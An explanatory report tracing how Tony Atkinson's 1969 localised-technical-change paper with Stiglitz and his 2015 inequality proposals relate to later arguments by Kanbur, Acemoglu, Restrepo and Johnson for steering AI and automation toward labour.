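# Tony Atkinson's influence on the economics of steering AI and automation toward labour

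## Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1969 theory and what Acemoglu credited to it

Tony Atkinson (1944–2017) was a British economist who studied inequality, poverty and taxation. He took up economics at Cambridge after volunteering for nine months in a hospital in a deprived part of Hamburg. He taught at Essex, University College London and the London School of Economics, and ran Nuffield College, Oxford, from 1994 to 2005. In *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018) highlight a 1970 article that changed how economists measure inequality, and *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015), a book with fifteen proposals for reducing it. In Proposal 1, Atkinson asks policy-makers to make the direction of technological change an explicit concern. Direction here means which techniques, tasks or factors of production (chiefly labour and capital) innovation improves, as distinct from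 how fast innovation proceeds.

Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and Simon Johnson have since argued for steering artificial intelligence (AI) and automation toward labour, as have Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in separate work. Steering means using policy or deliberate choice to alter the direction of technological change. Their conclusions resemble Atkinson's, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them, because economists had written about the direction of invention from the 1930s on, and two people can reach the same idea from the same older books.

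This report treats an idea as credited to Atkinson when a later text names him as a source for it in the argument, acknowledgements or references. It treats an idea as a parallel when it resembles his but the text does not name him as its source. Atkinson wrote about technology both early and late in his career, so it also matters which work a text cites and for which idea. Citing his 1969 paper for its theory of production does not credit him with the policy in his 2015 book.

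### The localised view

Atkinson wrote "A New View of Technological Change" with Stiglitz, whom he had met when Stiglitz was a Fulbright scholar in Cambridge. The six-page paper appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1969. It was one of Atkinson's first two academic articles, both in macroeconomics, as Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues note in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (2017).

Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1969 paper criticised the way economists represented technical progress. A production function gives the output that an economy can get from each combination of capital and labour, and it can be drawn as a curve of output per worker against capital per worker. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) describes the orthodox treatment of the 1960s, in which progress raised productivity at every ratio of capital to labour. In the simplest version, the gain was the same proportion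 everywhere, so an invention that made a highly mechanised factory 10% more productive also raised productivity by 10% in a workshop with hand tools, and at combinations of capital and labour that nobody used.

Atkinson and Stiglitz argued that each point on the curve is a technique with its own blueprint and know-how, and that the curve looks smooth only because many techniques lie close together. Yoshihara and Veneziani (2022), in *The general equilibrium effects of localised technological progress*, quote Atkinson and Stiglitz's objection that "the different points on the curve still represent different processes of production". An improvement to one blueprint may do little or nothing for the rest. Technical change is localised when it raises the curve around the technique in use, and perhaps around techniques with a similar amount of capital per worker, but leaves the rest of the curve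 where it was.

Atkinson and Stiglitz stressed learning by doing as the cause. Firms get better at the techniques they use but gain no experience with others, so past choices shape which techniques are good today.

Atkinson and Stiglitz also considered deliberate research. If progress improves all techniques together, a society has to decide only how much research to pay for. They pointed out that if progress is local, it must also ask "which technique should we improve?", because research can go to any process but the knowledge it produces is specific to that process.

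The following example, which is not from the 1969 paper, illustrates the difference. Technique A uses a lot of labour and little capital, technique B uses little labour and a lot of capital, and a unit of either input costs 1.

| | Labour per unit of output | Capital per unit of output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B at the start | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A after a 20% cut in inputs | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
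| B after a 20% cut in inputs | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

On the older view, both techniques get the 20% saving at once, so both cost 4 and firms have no more reason than before to prefer either. On the localised view, only one technique gets the saving, and firms choose that one. Labour per unit of output is then 3.2 if A improves and 0.8 if B does, a fourfold difference for the same cost saving. Total employment depends on how much more people buy at the lower price. For firms that began with A, output would have to grow by a quarter to keep employment level after an improvement in A, and to five times its original level after a switch to the improved B.

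Learning then favours the technique that firms have already chosen. Suppose that each period of use cuts the inputs of the technique in use by another 20%. B's cost falls from 4 to 3.2 and then to 2.56, while A, which nobody uses, still costs 5. With capital still at 1 a unit, a wage below about 0.69 would have made A the cheaper technique after B's first improvement. After B's third, the wage would have to drop below about 0.30. Yet A had the same scope for improvement at the start, and fell behind only because B got the first 20% improvement.

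The same reasoning applies to countries. According to the infant-industry argument, a government may do well to protect a new industry until its firms have learned enough to compete. In *Ramses Abul Naga writes about the life and work of Sir Tony Atkinson*, Abul Naga describes Atkinson's work with Stiglitz on technical change as a return to that argument.

### Induced innovation and the missing incentives

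Other economists had asked what kind of invention an economy produces before Atkinson and Stiglitz did. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks suggested that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital prompts inventions that economise on whichever has become more expensive. Charles Kennedy (1964), Paul Samuelson (1965) and others built models of this idea. The theory that factor prices or factor shares shape what is invented is called induced innovation, and Atkinson and Stiglitz mentioned it in passing.

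The models of the 1960s worked roughly as follows. Output depends on labour and on a second factor, say capital, each multiplied by a technology term that measures how productive it is. Firms can make labour more productive quickly only if they accept slower gains for capital, and Kennedy called the menu of possible combinations the innovation possibilities frontier. Write *s* for capital's share of income, *a* for the growth rate of labour's productivity term and *b* for that of capital's. Firms pick the point on the frontier that makes

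(1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*

as large as possible, which is the growth rate of output with the quantities of labour and capital held fixed. With a capital share of 0.3, an extra percentage point of progress for labour adds 0.7 of a point to output growth, and the same progress for capital adds 0.3. If capital's share rises, firms shift their effort toward capital.

The weakness of these models is the objective they give firms. Firms hire labour and capital to maximise profit, but they choose technology to cut current costs as fast as possible, and it is hard to say why a firm would do that. Samuelson saw the difficulty, and William Nordhaus pressed it in 1973. Having firms make every choice to maximise profits over time does not solve the problem, because they would then face increasing returns. Doubling labour and capital doubles output, and doubling the two technology terms as well quadruples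 it. Under such returns, a firm that takes prices as given has no best finite plan. It also cannot pay for research, because wages and the earnings of capital already use up its revenue.

Economists had no good way round this until they could put monopoly into models of growth, as Paul Romer did in 1990. Acemoglu in 1998 and Michael Kiley in 1999 then applied the method to the direction of invention, and the result is called directed technical change. In these models, innovators choose which technology to develop, and separate firms use it. Some machines work with labour and others with the other factor, and each innovator has a monopoly on its own machine, which it rents out. Expected profit determines which kind they develop. The firms that rent the machines take the technology as given, so they don't face the problem of increasing returns.

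The 1969 paper falls between these two bodies of work. Atkinson and Stiglitz went further than the induced-innovation theorists by breaking the production function up into techniques. But they offered no model of research incentives, and Acemoglu argues that the obstacle that held up induced innovation would have stopped them too. In *The Neoclassical Approach to Induced Technical Change*, Brugger and Gehrke (2016) trace the line from Hicks to Acemoglu and still find the newer models unsatisfactory in a number of respects.

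### Acemoglu's assessment

Acemoglu credits the 1969 paper more fully than any other economist who later argued for redirecting AI. He does so in an article that came out as a working paper in April 2014 and in the *Economic Journal* in March 2015. He calls the 1969 paper "seminal" and says it was ahead of its time in stressing localised and biased technologies. He also thanks Atkinson for "useful suggestions". Atkinson therefore knew of Acemoglu's survey of the field by April 2014, before his own book appeared. His suggestions are not on record, and influence could have run in either direction.

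Acemoglu writes that Atkinson and Stiglitz's insights have a place in several modern analyses, but that "in many cases these analyses themselves did not directly build on their work". One of his examples is the model of tasks that he and David Autor published in 2011, in which new technologies apply to individual activities, as they do in the 1969 paper. He traces that model to Joseph Zeira's work, his own with Fabrizio Zilibotti, and Autor's with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. He likewise begins his account of directed technical change with the growth models of around 1990.

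The 1969 paper's influence is clearer in development economics. Technology that rich countries develop for their own conditions may be of little use in poor ones. For example, satellite guidance for tractors does nothing for a farm without tractors. Atkinson and Stiglitz had mentioned this possibility. In *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, Basu and Weil (1996) list the 1969 paper among their references and build a growth model in which learning improves technology only at the current ratio of capital to labour and at ratios near it. In slides for a talk, Acemoglu (2022) again explicitly credits Atkinson and Stiglitz, together with Frances Stewart and with Basu and Weil, for the point that capital-intensive technology suits capital-poor countries badly.

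Acemoglu thinks Atkinson and Stiglitz's theory is incomplete. Rich countries lead in technology because they spend money on research, and a model in which all progress comes from learning by doing leaves that out. In his alternative model with Zilibotti, the North does all the research and the South copies the results without paying. Northern innovators earn nothing from Southern users, so they design for the North's plentiful skilled workers. Enforcing patents in the South would draw some research toward Southern needs. It would not have this effect in a pure learning model, where firms learn only from what they already do.

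On inequality, Acemoglu finds that neither Atkinson and Stiglitz nor the induced-innovation theorists "dwelt much" on what their approach implied. To compare them he had to write down a version of the learning story himself, and it can give the opposite answer to induced innovation. Suppose that skilled workers become scarcer, and that firms cannot easily replace them with unskilled ones (in technical terms, that the elasticity of substitution is below 1). Their pay then rises by more than their numbers fall, their share of income goes up, and in the induced-innovation model firms put more effort into making skilled workers productive. In the learning model, fewer skilled workers means less practice at skilled work, and so slower improvement in it. Where firms can replace skilled workers easily, the two theories agree that scarcity slows such progress. (One summarising sentence in the published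 article has the two cases the wrong way round; the derivation just before it gives them as here.)

Acemoglu thinks induced innovation comes closest to the truth, though it isn't exactly right. In his own result, when a factor is scarce and hard to replace, innovators tend to raise its productivity, but technology as a whole becomes biased against it. Relative demand for the factor falls because firms need less of it for each unit of output. This matters for any plan to help workers, because a technology can make them more productive and still reduce employers' demand for them.

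Near the end of the article, Acemoglu discusses technological unemployment as one of the applications he thought underdeveloped. Sceptics point out that employment has grown for 200 years despite repeated disruptive technologies. Those who worry point to American and European workers who cannot find jobs, or whose real wages have stagnated or fallen. Localised technological change could reconcile the two views. Progress may once have improved techniques that raised wages and the demand for labour, but now, for "institutional, technological and supply reasons", improve techniques that do not. Technology could then be causing unemployment today without contradicting the historical record. Acemoglu offers this as a possibility, without a model or data. This is where he brings the 1969 theory closest to the later argument about AI, because the fate of workers depends on which techniques improve,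 and institutions help determine which ones do.

Yoshihara and Veneziani later supplied a model. They credit Atkinson and Stiglitz for the localised view and, like them, treat innovation as a result of learning by doing. In the model, capitalists adopt whichever technique yields the highest rate of profit. A localised innovation can create unemployment that persists in equilibrium, as Acemoglu had conjectured, while profits rise. But other innovations lower the profit rate, in some cases to zero, and where full employment returns, many divisions of income between wages and profits are possible. The model does not estimate how likely unemployment is.

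The 1969 paper does not propose a way to help labour. In *Working with a great public intellectual*, Stiglitz (2018) recalls it with pride, because the *Economic Journal* later counted it among the ten most important articles the journal had published in a century. But he describes its subject as "quite different" from inequality, the topic to which Atkinson devoted his life. The theory explains why it matters whether research goes to technique A or technique B, but it gives no reason to prefer A for the sake of the people A would employ.

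## Atkinson's 2015 policy proposal and its first development by Ravi Kanbur

Forty-five years after his paper with Stiglitz, Atkinson gave a reason to favour techniques that employ people when he turned to what governments could do about inequality. In Proposal 1 of *The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality'*, the list on his website, he wrote that the direction of technological change "should be an explicit concern of policy-makers", who should encourage innovation "in a form that increases the employability of workers" and that "emphasises the human dimension of service provision".

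In slides for a Stockholm talk in November 2015, Atkinson (2015) listed the proposal under employment and wages, next to a target for unemployment and a national pay policy. Employability here means how much a worker is worth hiring, compared with using a machine or hiring nobody, and the human dimension is the part of a service that consists of dealing with a person.

Atkinson (2014) first set out the proposal in *After Piketty?*, as one of twelve responses to Thomas Piketty's bestseller on wealth. There, he treated human service chiefly as a means of keeping workers employable. His 2015 book makes it a separate aim alongside employability, so a service may be worth keeping human for the people who receive it as well as for the jobs.

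### Why firms may choose the wrong technology

The case for employability starts from a model of robots that Atkinson took from a 2013 lecture by the economist Lawrence Summers. Capital does two jobs in it. Some capital, K₁, works alongside people, and some, K₂, replaces them. With L for labour, output is

Y = F(K₁, AL + BK₂)

where A measures how productive a worker is and B how productive a unit of robot capital is. A firm pays a wage *w* for A units of work from a person, and a return *r* for B units of work from a robot. It therefore starts to use robots when *w*/*r* reaches A/B.

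Until then, growth follows the usual pattern, in which capital per worker rises, wages go up and the return on capital falls. Once robots come in, *w*/*r* stays at A/B. The economy keeps growing as capital accumulates, but workers gain nothing from it. The ratio of total wages to total profits is A/B divided by capital per worker, so the labour share falls as capital per worker rises.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 units of capital per worker, firms use some robots in every case, and A/B is 5. Wages are then half as large as profits, and the labour share is a third. Research that doubles B cuts this share to a fifth, while research that doubles A raises it to a half. If F has constant returns to scale, the wage also rises in proportion to A and falls as B rises. These results depend on robots being perfect substitutes for workers. Where they are not, a higher A can reduce the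 demand for workers, as Acemoglu warned.

Atkinson stresses that robots raised B because somebody chose to invest in them, when they could have invested in raising A instead. In *Inequality*, a lecture he gave in Trento, he says that businessmen, investors, research managers, governments and consumers all make such decisions. His example is a company that replaces its warehouse staff with robots and delivers its goods by drone. Besides any cost savings, the company no longer depends on a workforce that expects decent treatment and a living wage. Where only the interests of capital count, Atkinson expects firms to lean toward replacing labour, because that reduces the risk of future industrial conflict.

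Firms also choose a direction for technological change without doing any research. *Can we reduce income inequality in OECD countries?* (Atkinson, 2015) applies learning by doing, as in the 1969 paper, to the distribution of income, since the way a firm produces today affects who earns what later. Atkinson sees no reason to think that firms concerned only with shareholder value will give enough weight to workers and consumers.

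The same article compares technology policy with education, the usual remedy for unequal pay. In its model, demand shifts toward skilled workers at a rate *g*, and people acquire skills at a speed *b* in response to the pay premium for skill. The premium eventually settles at a level that exceeds the cost of education by *g*/*b*. Education policy affects *b*, and Atkinson argues that governments can also influence *g*. In this model, halving *g* narrows the gap as much as doubling *b*.

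Atkinson's case for human service concerns instead what consumers want. Products often come with a service, such as advice on how to use them, reassurance about the choice, or just a smile. When the two are sold only together, buyers cannot show what they would pay for the service alone, and Atkinson sees no reason to expect the market to provide the right mix. A drone could deliver meals on wheels to housebound people, possibly at the lowest cost, but for many of them the visit is an essential part of the service. He told *Prospect* in 2015 that he would regard a taxi without a driver to talk to as a loss of service.

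### Research funds and other instruments

Atkinson's main instrument is public money for research. He cites Mariana Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011) to show that governments supported much of the fundamental research that firms later turned into products. In Trento he gave the example of the touchscreen, since one of its inventors worked at the Royal Radar Establishment, a British public body.

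In *How to spread the wealth*, which *Foreign Affairs* put online in December 2015, Atkinson (2016) argues that governments should consider employment and other social needs when they allocate research funds. He suggests that it might make sense to shift priority from driverless cars, which would probably reduce jobs, to technology that helps old people stay in their homes, which would increase the demand for carers.

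Atkinson's example involves a choice between two products, and the jobs depend on which is chosen, whereas in the robot model society chooses between two ways of doing the same work. The example is plausible but rough, because whether technology for living at home adds jobs depends partly on how many people would otherwise have worked in residential care, and he gives no figures. He also does not explain in these articles how an official should forecast a research project's effect on employment.

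He mentions other instruments more briefly. Industrial policy could influence which techniques firms gain experience with. When governments commission a service, they could also require that a person provide it, which would directly raise the demand for labour. Conversely, he argues that austerity programmes that treat human contact as dispensable help shift income from workers to capital.

None of this changes who makes decisions inside firms, so Atkinson also turns to bargaining power. In Proposal 2 he calls for a proper balance of power among stakeholders. The proposal would make competition policy take account of distribution, give trade unions a legal framework for representing workers on level terms, and set up a Social and Economic Council that includes employers, unions and other non-governmental bodies. In the 2014 article he introduces the corresponding proposal as another way to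 influence the direction of technology. He also notes that biased technological change may itself have helped to weaken unions. If so, the two could reinforce each other, because weaker unions leave owners freer to choose technology that replaces workers, which weakens unions further.

Atkinson expected critics to say that a living wage would speed the replacement of workers by robots. In response, he proposed guaranteeing public employment to anyone who wants it. He also wanted the state to buy minority stakes in companies through a sovereign wealth fund, so that the public would share the profits if automation went ahead anyway.

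### Whom Atkinson credited

In his articles of 2014 and February 2015, Atkinson credits Summers for the robot model, Mazzucato for the role of public research and John Kenneth Galbraith for the idea of countervailing power. He cites Carl Frey and Michael Osborne only in a footnote, for their estimate that computerisation could affect 47% of American jobs. He cites Acemoglu once, for a 2001 article with Philippe Aghion and Giovanni Violante on technology and the decline of unions, and does not mention directed technical change. Neither bibliography includes Hicks or Atkinson's 1969 paper with Stiglitz, even though some of the reasoning about learning by doing is the same as in that paper.

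He said more in the *Prospect* interview, where he traced the idea to his student days. People working on "induced technological change" had taught him that firms decide which technology to use and which to improve. That fits the dates, since the models of Kennedy and Samuelson appeared shortly before he graduated in 1966. He also recalled a 1964 book in which James Meade, another of his teachers, considered what would happen if automation removed the demand for labour. Meade concluded that who owned the capital would then matter a great deal, and he influenced Atkinson's proposals on wealth more than Proposal 1.

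Both articles grew out of a lecture Atkinson gave in Vienna in May 2014. He knew of Acemoglu's survey by then, but he credits the older theory of induced innovation, from which Acemoglu's models also descend. Their ideas may therefore be similar more because they share a source than because either man influenced the other.

### What reviewers doubted

The sharpest criticism of Proposal 1 came from Australia, in McAuley (2015), *McAuley finds much to commend in Atkinson's latest work on inequality*. McAuley considers the proposal's wording uncontentious but thinks Atkinson's elaboration amounts to slowing the substitution of capital for labour. He points to postwar Britain, which kept to labour-intensive manufacturing while Germany and Japan invested in labour-saving machinery. British firms lost their lead and their reputation for reliable goods. McAuley also finds too little in the book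 on how policy can shape an economy so that incomes are fairly equal before taxes and benefits, as they are in Switzerland.

Atkinson did not want to keep every job. In a May 2015 lecture at the RSA, a British charity, he said that robots should take over the harmful work in a car paint shop, while people should go on delivering meals on wheels, according to the RSA's report *Inequality and technology* (2015). The report's writer took this as choosing the social good over the economic one, but on Atkinson's own argument the meals are an economic matter too, because the recipients value the visit and market prices may not reflect that. McAuley's objection is stronger in manufacturing, where customers care about the product and rarely meet the person who made it. Atkinson could reply that raising A also takes investment in machinery that makes workers more productive, but he offers no way to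 tell in advance which machinery will do that.

The RSA's writer agreed that governments should weigh the social effects of the research they fund, but warned that trying to stop technological change would harm the economy, and put more hope in digital learning. Atkinson's general answer to objections about efficiency, which he gave to *Prospect*, was that the supposed trade-off between equality and efficiency comes from a theory in which firms have no market power and everyone has perfect information. In an economy with monopolies and involuntary unemployment, it is not clear that the trade-off exists. This argument weakens the presumption against intervening, but it does not show that redirecting research would succeed.

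An earlier review by the RSA (2015) was doubtful about Proposal 2, calling the Social and Economic Council outdated because the economic structure and union movement that such bodies relied on have largely gone. This criticism also matters for Proposal 1, because the council is one of the few places where workers without a strong union could have a say on technology.

### Kanbur's three responses

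Ravi Kanbur, a development economist at Cornell University, had served on the World Bank commission on global poverty that Atkinson chaired. In *Tony Atkinson and What Can Be Done About Inequality*, a review of the book written shortly after Atkinson's death, Kanbur (2017) called the first of its fifteen proposals perhaps the most radical. Economists usually take technology as given, work out how it affects wages and jobs, and then propose taxes and transfers to offset the harm. Atkinson questioned whether they should take it as given. Kanbur quotes him as complaining that governments do not evidently consider distribution when they support innovation, and concluding that the whole cabinet is responsible for reducing inequality.

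Kanbur also connects the proposal, which Atkinson made on behalf of workers, with Atkinson's early career. He writes that a body of theory going back to Kenneth Arrow, and including the early work of Atkinson and Stiglitz, suggests that governments may need to intervene in technology even for the sake of efficiency.

In *On three canonical responses to labour saving technical change*, a column based on a talk in Arrow's honour, Kanbur (2018) then discusses Proposal 1 alongside the two usual remedies. One is education, which increases the supply of skilled workers as demand for them grows. Kanbur thinks it can only partly solve the problem. Arrow had argued in 1973 that employers may use degrees to pick out able people, in which case more degrees would not make anyone more productive. People also learn many skills at work, and can't learn them there once the work disappears. And schooling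 takes 15 to 20 years to produce results, which is too long to help a steelworker who loses his job at 40.

The other usual remedy is to tax the winners and support that steelworker, who may live another forty years. Economists generally consider cash the most efficient support. Kanbur worries that cash does not replace the dignity of earning a wage, and that some societies regard means tests as degrading. Public works need no means test, because only people who cannot earn more elsewhere will turn up, but participants want to do something useful rather than dig holes and fill them in again.

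Kanbur credits Atkinson with the response of altering the technology so that fewer workers lose their jobs. He calls it the least developed of the three responses and "perhaps the most powerful response of all". His research agenda is for economists to find out why market forces produce labour-saving technology, whether a bias against less skilled labour reinforces itself, and which policies would best change the direction of technology. In the review, he had added that they could build on existing models of innovation by working out who gains and who loses in them.

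Kanbur says that this response is "largely absent" from both research and policy debate, and that the literature on innovation is almost all about efficiency, such as whether markets fund enough research. This is wrong as a description of economic theory. On innovation he cites Arrow (1962) and Romer (1990) but neither Hicks nor Acemoglu, although economists working on directed technical change had been studying his first question for twenty years. In *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, Hémous and Olsen (2021) survey research relating the direction of innovation to growing inequality, and discuss whether that direction is efficient. The 1969 paper's account of learning by doing was already relevant to whether bias reinforces itself.

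He is closer to the truth about policy. Chataway and Spisak, in *The Direction of Technological Change and Disparities*, a 2017 workshop paper on the Brookings Institution's website, had already discussed Proposal 1 alongside Acemoglu's models and credited it to Atkinson. They describe a 2012 finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that carbon taxes and research subsidies could redirect innovation toward clean technology, and that temporary measures could be enough. They also show that scholars of science policy had discussed the direction of innovation for years. But the economic model of intervention they describe in most detail concerns the climate. Atkinson is the economist they cite for the proposal that governments deliberately redirect technology to reduce its effects on inequality.

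## Acemoglu, Restrepo and Johnson on redirecting automation

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University had already modelled why market forces produce labour-saving technology when Kanbur raised the question in 2018. In their model, firms can invest in automation, using machines or software for tasks that workers did before, or in creating new work for people. *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) applied the model to artificial intelligence and argued that markets may invest too much in automation.

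### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, such as welding, painting and inspecting a car, and a firm gives each task to people or to machines. In the standard account, by contrast, technology makes workers better at everything they do, so wages rise along with productivity. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, an innovation can change one task and leave the others alone, as in the 1969 theory, but they credit the task-based approach to later economists.

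Automating a task has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the loss of work for the people who did the task. The productivity effect is the extra demand, at the firms that automate and at others, for people to do the tasks that have not been automated. It arises because automation lowers costs, which lets firms cut prices and expand.

Suppose production takes ten tasks, firms spend a tenth of their revenue on each, and people do six of them. The labour share is then 60%. If a machine takes over one of the six, the labour share drops to 50%, however much output grows. Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output, so output must rise by 20% to keep total wages unchanged. The equal spending is a simplification, but Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude more generally that automation always lowers the labour share, because it raises productivity by more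 than it raises wages and employment.

Yet the labour share stayed roughly constant for most of the past two centuries. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that innovation also created new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. In the example, the labour share returns to 60% if a new task for people replaces one that machines did. When farms mechanised in the nineteenth century, agriculture needed fewer workers, but factories and offices created clerical and specialised manual jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo blame the disappointing growth of American wages and employment since about 2000 partly on slow productivity growth but more on a shortage of new tasks.

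Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but raises productivity little. If a task costs 100 in wages, a machine that does it for 95 displaces the same workers as a machine that does it for 20, but saves 5 instead of 80. Those savings can raise demand for other work, so a mediocre machine may be worse for workers than an excellent one, as long as they still have other tasks to move to. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected much AI to be so-so because it was moving into tasks that people do well, such as recognising speech and images.

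### Evidence from robots and taxes

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020). They compared 722 American commuting zones (areas within which people live and work) between 1990 and 2007. Some zones had more of the industries that were adopting robots. To separate advances in robotics from other American trends, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period.

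These national figures depend partly on a model, because comparing places shows only how one did relative to another. Robots in Detroit may also make cars cheaper for people in Texas, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate such gains separately. The losses were largest for workers in the lower half of the pay distribution and those without a college degree.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated effective US tax rates on labour and capital, after allowances. They put the rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, and the rate on equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

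As a rough illustration, suppose taxes add 30% to the cost of a worker and 5% to the cost of a machine. Before tax, the worker costs 100 and the machine 110. After tax, they cost 130 and 115.50, so the firm automates and saves 14.50, even though the machine uses more resources than the worker. In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's simulation, the best combination of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The model predicts these gains, whereas the tax rates are measured and depend on accounting choices.

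### Why markets may choose badly

Acemoglu and Restrepo distrust the market's choice of AI for reasons besides taxes. They argue that employers automate more than is good for society because they respond to wages, which are often higher than what a worker could produce elsewhere. Employment may also have a social value that firms ignore, for example if people with jobs are happier and make better citizens.

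Innovators do not collect all the benefits of their work, because others build on it. Once one approach to a technology gets ahead, researchers and companies follow it even if another would have been more productive. Learning by doing has the same effect in the 1969 theory, but here Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, Giovanni Dosi, and Acemoglu's own work.

They also blame the values of Silicon Valley, where companies earn prestige by removing fallible humans from production and increasingly shape university research. The American government once offset private priorities by funding research, but has become more timid about steering it. AI that creates new tasks may also need funding or cooperation that nobody provides. Software could work out how each pupil learns best, but schools would need money for more teachers to act on it. Nurses could use AI to diagnose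 and treat more conditions, but doctors and hospitals might resist.

Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that they have no definitive evidence that research is going to the wrong kind of AI. They list reasons why a market might go wrong but do not show by how much. Several of these reasons parallel Atkinson's arguments about firms and research funding. Their paper cites Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State*, which Atkinson had also cited, but nothing by Atkinson or Stiglitz.

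### *Power and Progress*

Acemoglu and the MIT economist Simon Johnson examine a thousand years of technological history in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that most people benefit from a new technology only if they have enough power to influence how others use it. They count persuasion as a form of power, including the ability of technology leaders to make their own vision of the future seem inevitable.

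Acemoglu and Johnson list the 1969 paper among their references, but not Atkinson's 2015 book. In their bibliographic essay, they name the paper first among the earlier economics their approach builds on and credit it with the localised view of innovation.

They give this credit when discussing how productivity affects wages. When they discuss the direction of technology as a choice, they trace the idea from Hicks to directed technical change, as is usual, and leave out Atkinson and Stiglitz, who raised the same question in 1969. They also criticise recent books on automation by Carl Frey, Daniel Susskind and others for treating its direction as given, but do not discuss Atkinson's book, which avoids this mistake.

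Acemoglu and Johnson are the first to give a full theory and history of how political and social power shapes technological choices, and they believe their account is original. But Atkinson had already argued in 2014 that a better balance of power among stakeholders would influence the direction of technology.

Like Atkinson, Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to support research that helps workers. They also propose a test for identifying such technologies, which Atkinson lacked. They suggest that a technology that lowers labour's share of value added is probably automation, and that governments should subsidise technologies that raise it. The test is easiest to apply after firms have used a technology, which may be too late to decide what to develop.

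They differ more on taxes. Atkinson proposed taxes mainly to redistribute income and wealth. Acemoglu and Johnson want to reduce the tax advantage that machines have over workers. But they consider a tax on automation itself impractical for now, because officials cannot easily tell automation from other uses of digital technology.

Atkinson wanted stronger unions, as do Acemoglu and Johnson. He also wanted a Social and Economic Council and public stakes in companies. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on changing what the technology industry tries to build. They reject the view that a future with fewer jobs is inevitable and makes a universal basic income necessary.

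### Pro-worker AI

In February 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, tried to define what the industry should build. Technology is pro-worker, in their definition, if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change:

| Kind of change | What it does |
|---|---|
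| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at their present tasks |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at their present tasks |
| Automating | Gives workers' tasks to machines |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do tasks that once took an expert |
| Creating new tasks | Gives people work that did not exist before |

In their account, only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. This standard is stricter than Atkinson's aim of raising A, the productivity of a worker. Raising A counts as labour-augmenting but, as Acemoglu had warned, it can reduce the demand for workers.

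Their main example is aircraft maintenance. One hypothetical AI tool watches through a camera on a hard hat and gives instructions detailed enough for an untrained person to do the repair. Another analyses the data and photographs that a trained mechanic uploads, suggests tests, and generates practice cases. Both would help the airline get cheap and reliable repairs, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

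Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is often better suited to working with people than to replacing them, because a tool that acts alone must be almost flawless, while one that advises people need not be. They trace this ideal to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 of a partnership between brains and computers. Their nine policy directions include government grants, AI for health care and education, a voice for workers, changes to the tax code, and protection against companies that train AI on workers' expertise without paying for it. The first three closely resemble instruments that Atkinson proposed, although Acemoglu and colleagues do not mention him in their introduction or acknowledgements.

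Acemoglu also made the case to general readers that summer. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), published in *The Atlantic*, he argued that society could redirect AI so that it does not increase inequality as earlier digital technology had. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) ran in translation, he called for equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data.

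Acemoglu's book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* (2026) puts workers at the centre of a broader political programme. He thinks liberalism abandoned the working class in favour of the college-educated, a theme he discussed on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*. Jacobin's reviewer took the case seriously but wanted more on how workers organise (*The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House*, 2026), which Atkinson had at least addressed in Proposal 2.

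On 17 August 2026, *The Economist* published an article calling Acemoglu "oddly unconvincing". It criticised both his research on institutions and his work on AI, according to Mindel's *Extraordinary Machine* (2026). Il Post's *L'"Economist" contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) reports that the magazine also questioned how highly other economists regard him. Acemoglu told reporters that the article "feels like a hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*. Yıldız's *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (2026) reports that the magazine printed a letter from him, in which he replied that if this was its best answer to 33 years of work, its own criticism was the unconvincing one.

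That retort does not settle who is right about AI. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* defended Acemoglu's concern for workers but shared the complaint that his proposals were too vague.

### Can anyone choose in advance?

The blogger Noah Smith had made the complaint about vagueness in detail in Noahpinion's *Book review*, about nine months after *Power and Progress* came out. He doubts that inventors can choose from a "menu" of technologies. He found no case in the book of a government or union pushing a company toward a different technology for the sake of workers. The unions that Acemoglu and Johnson praise for their conduct in the 1960s demanded training on new machines rather than different machines.

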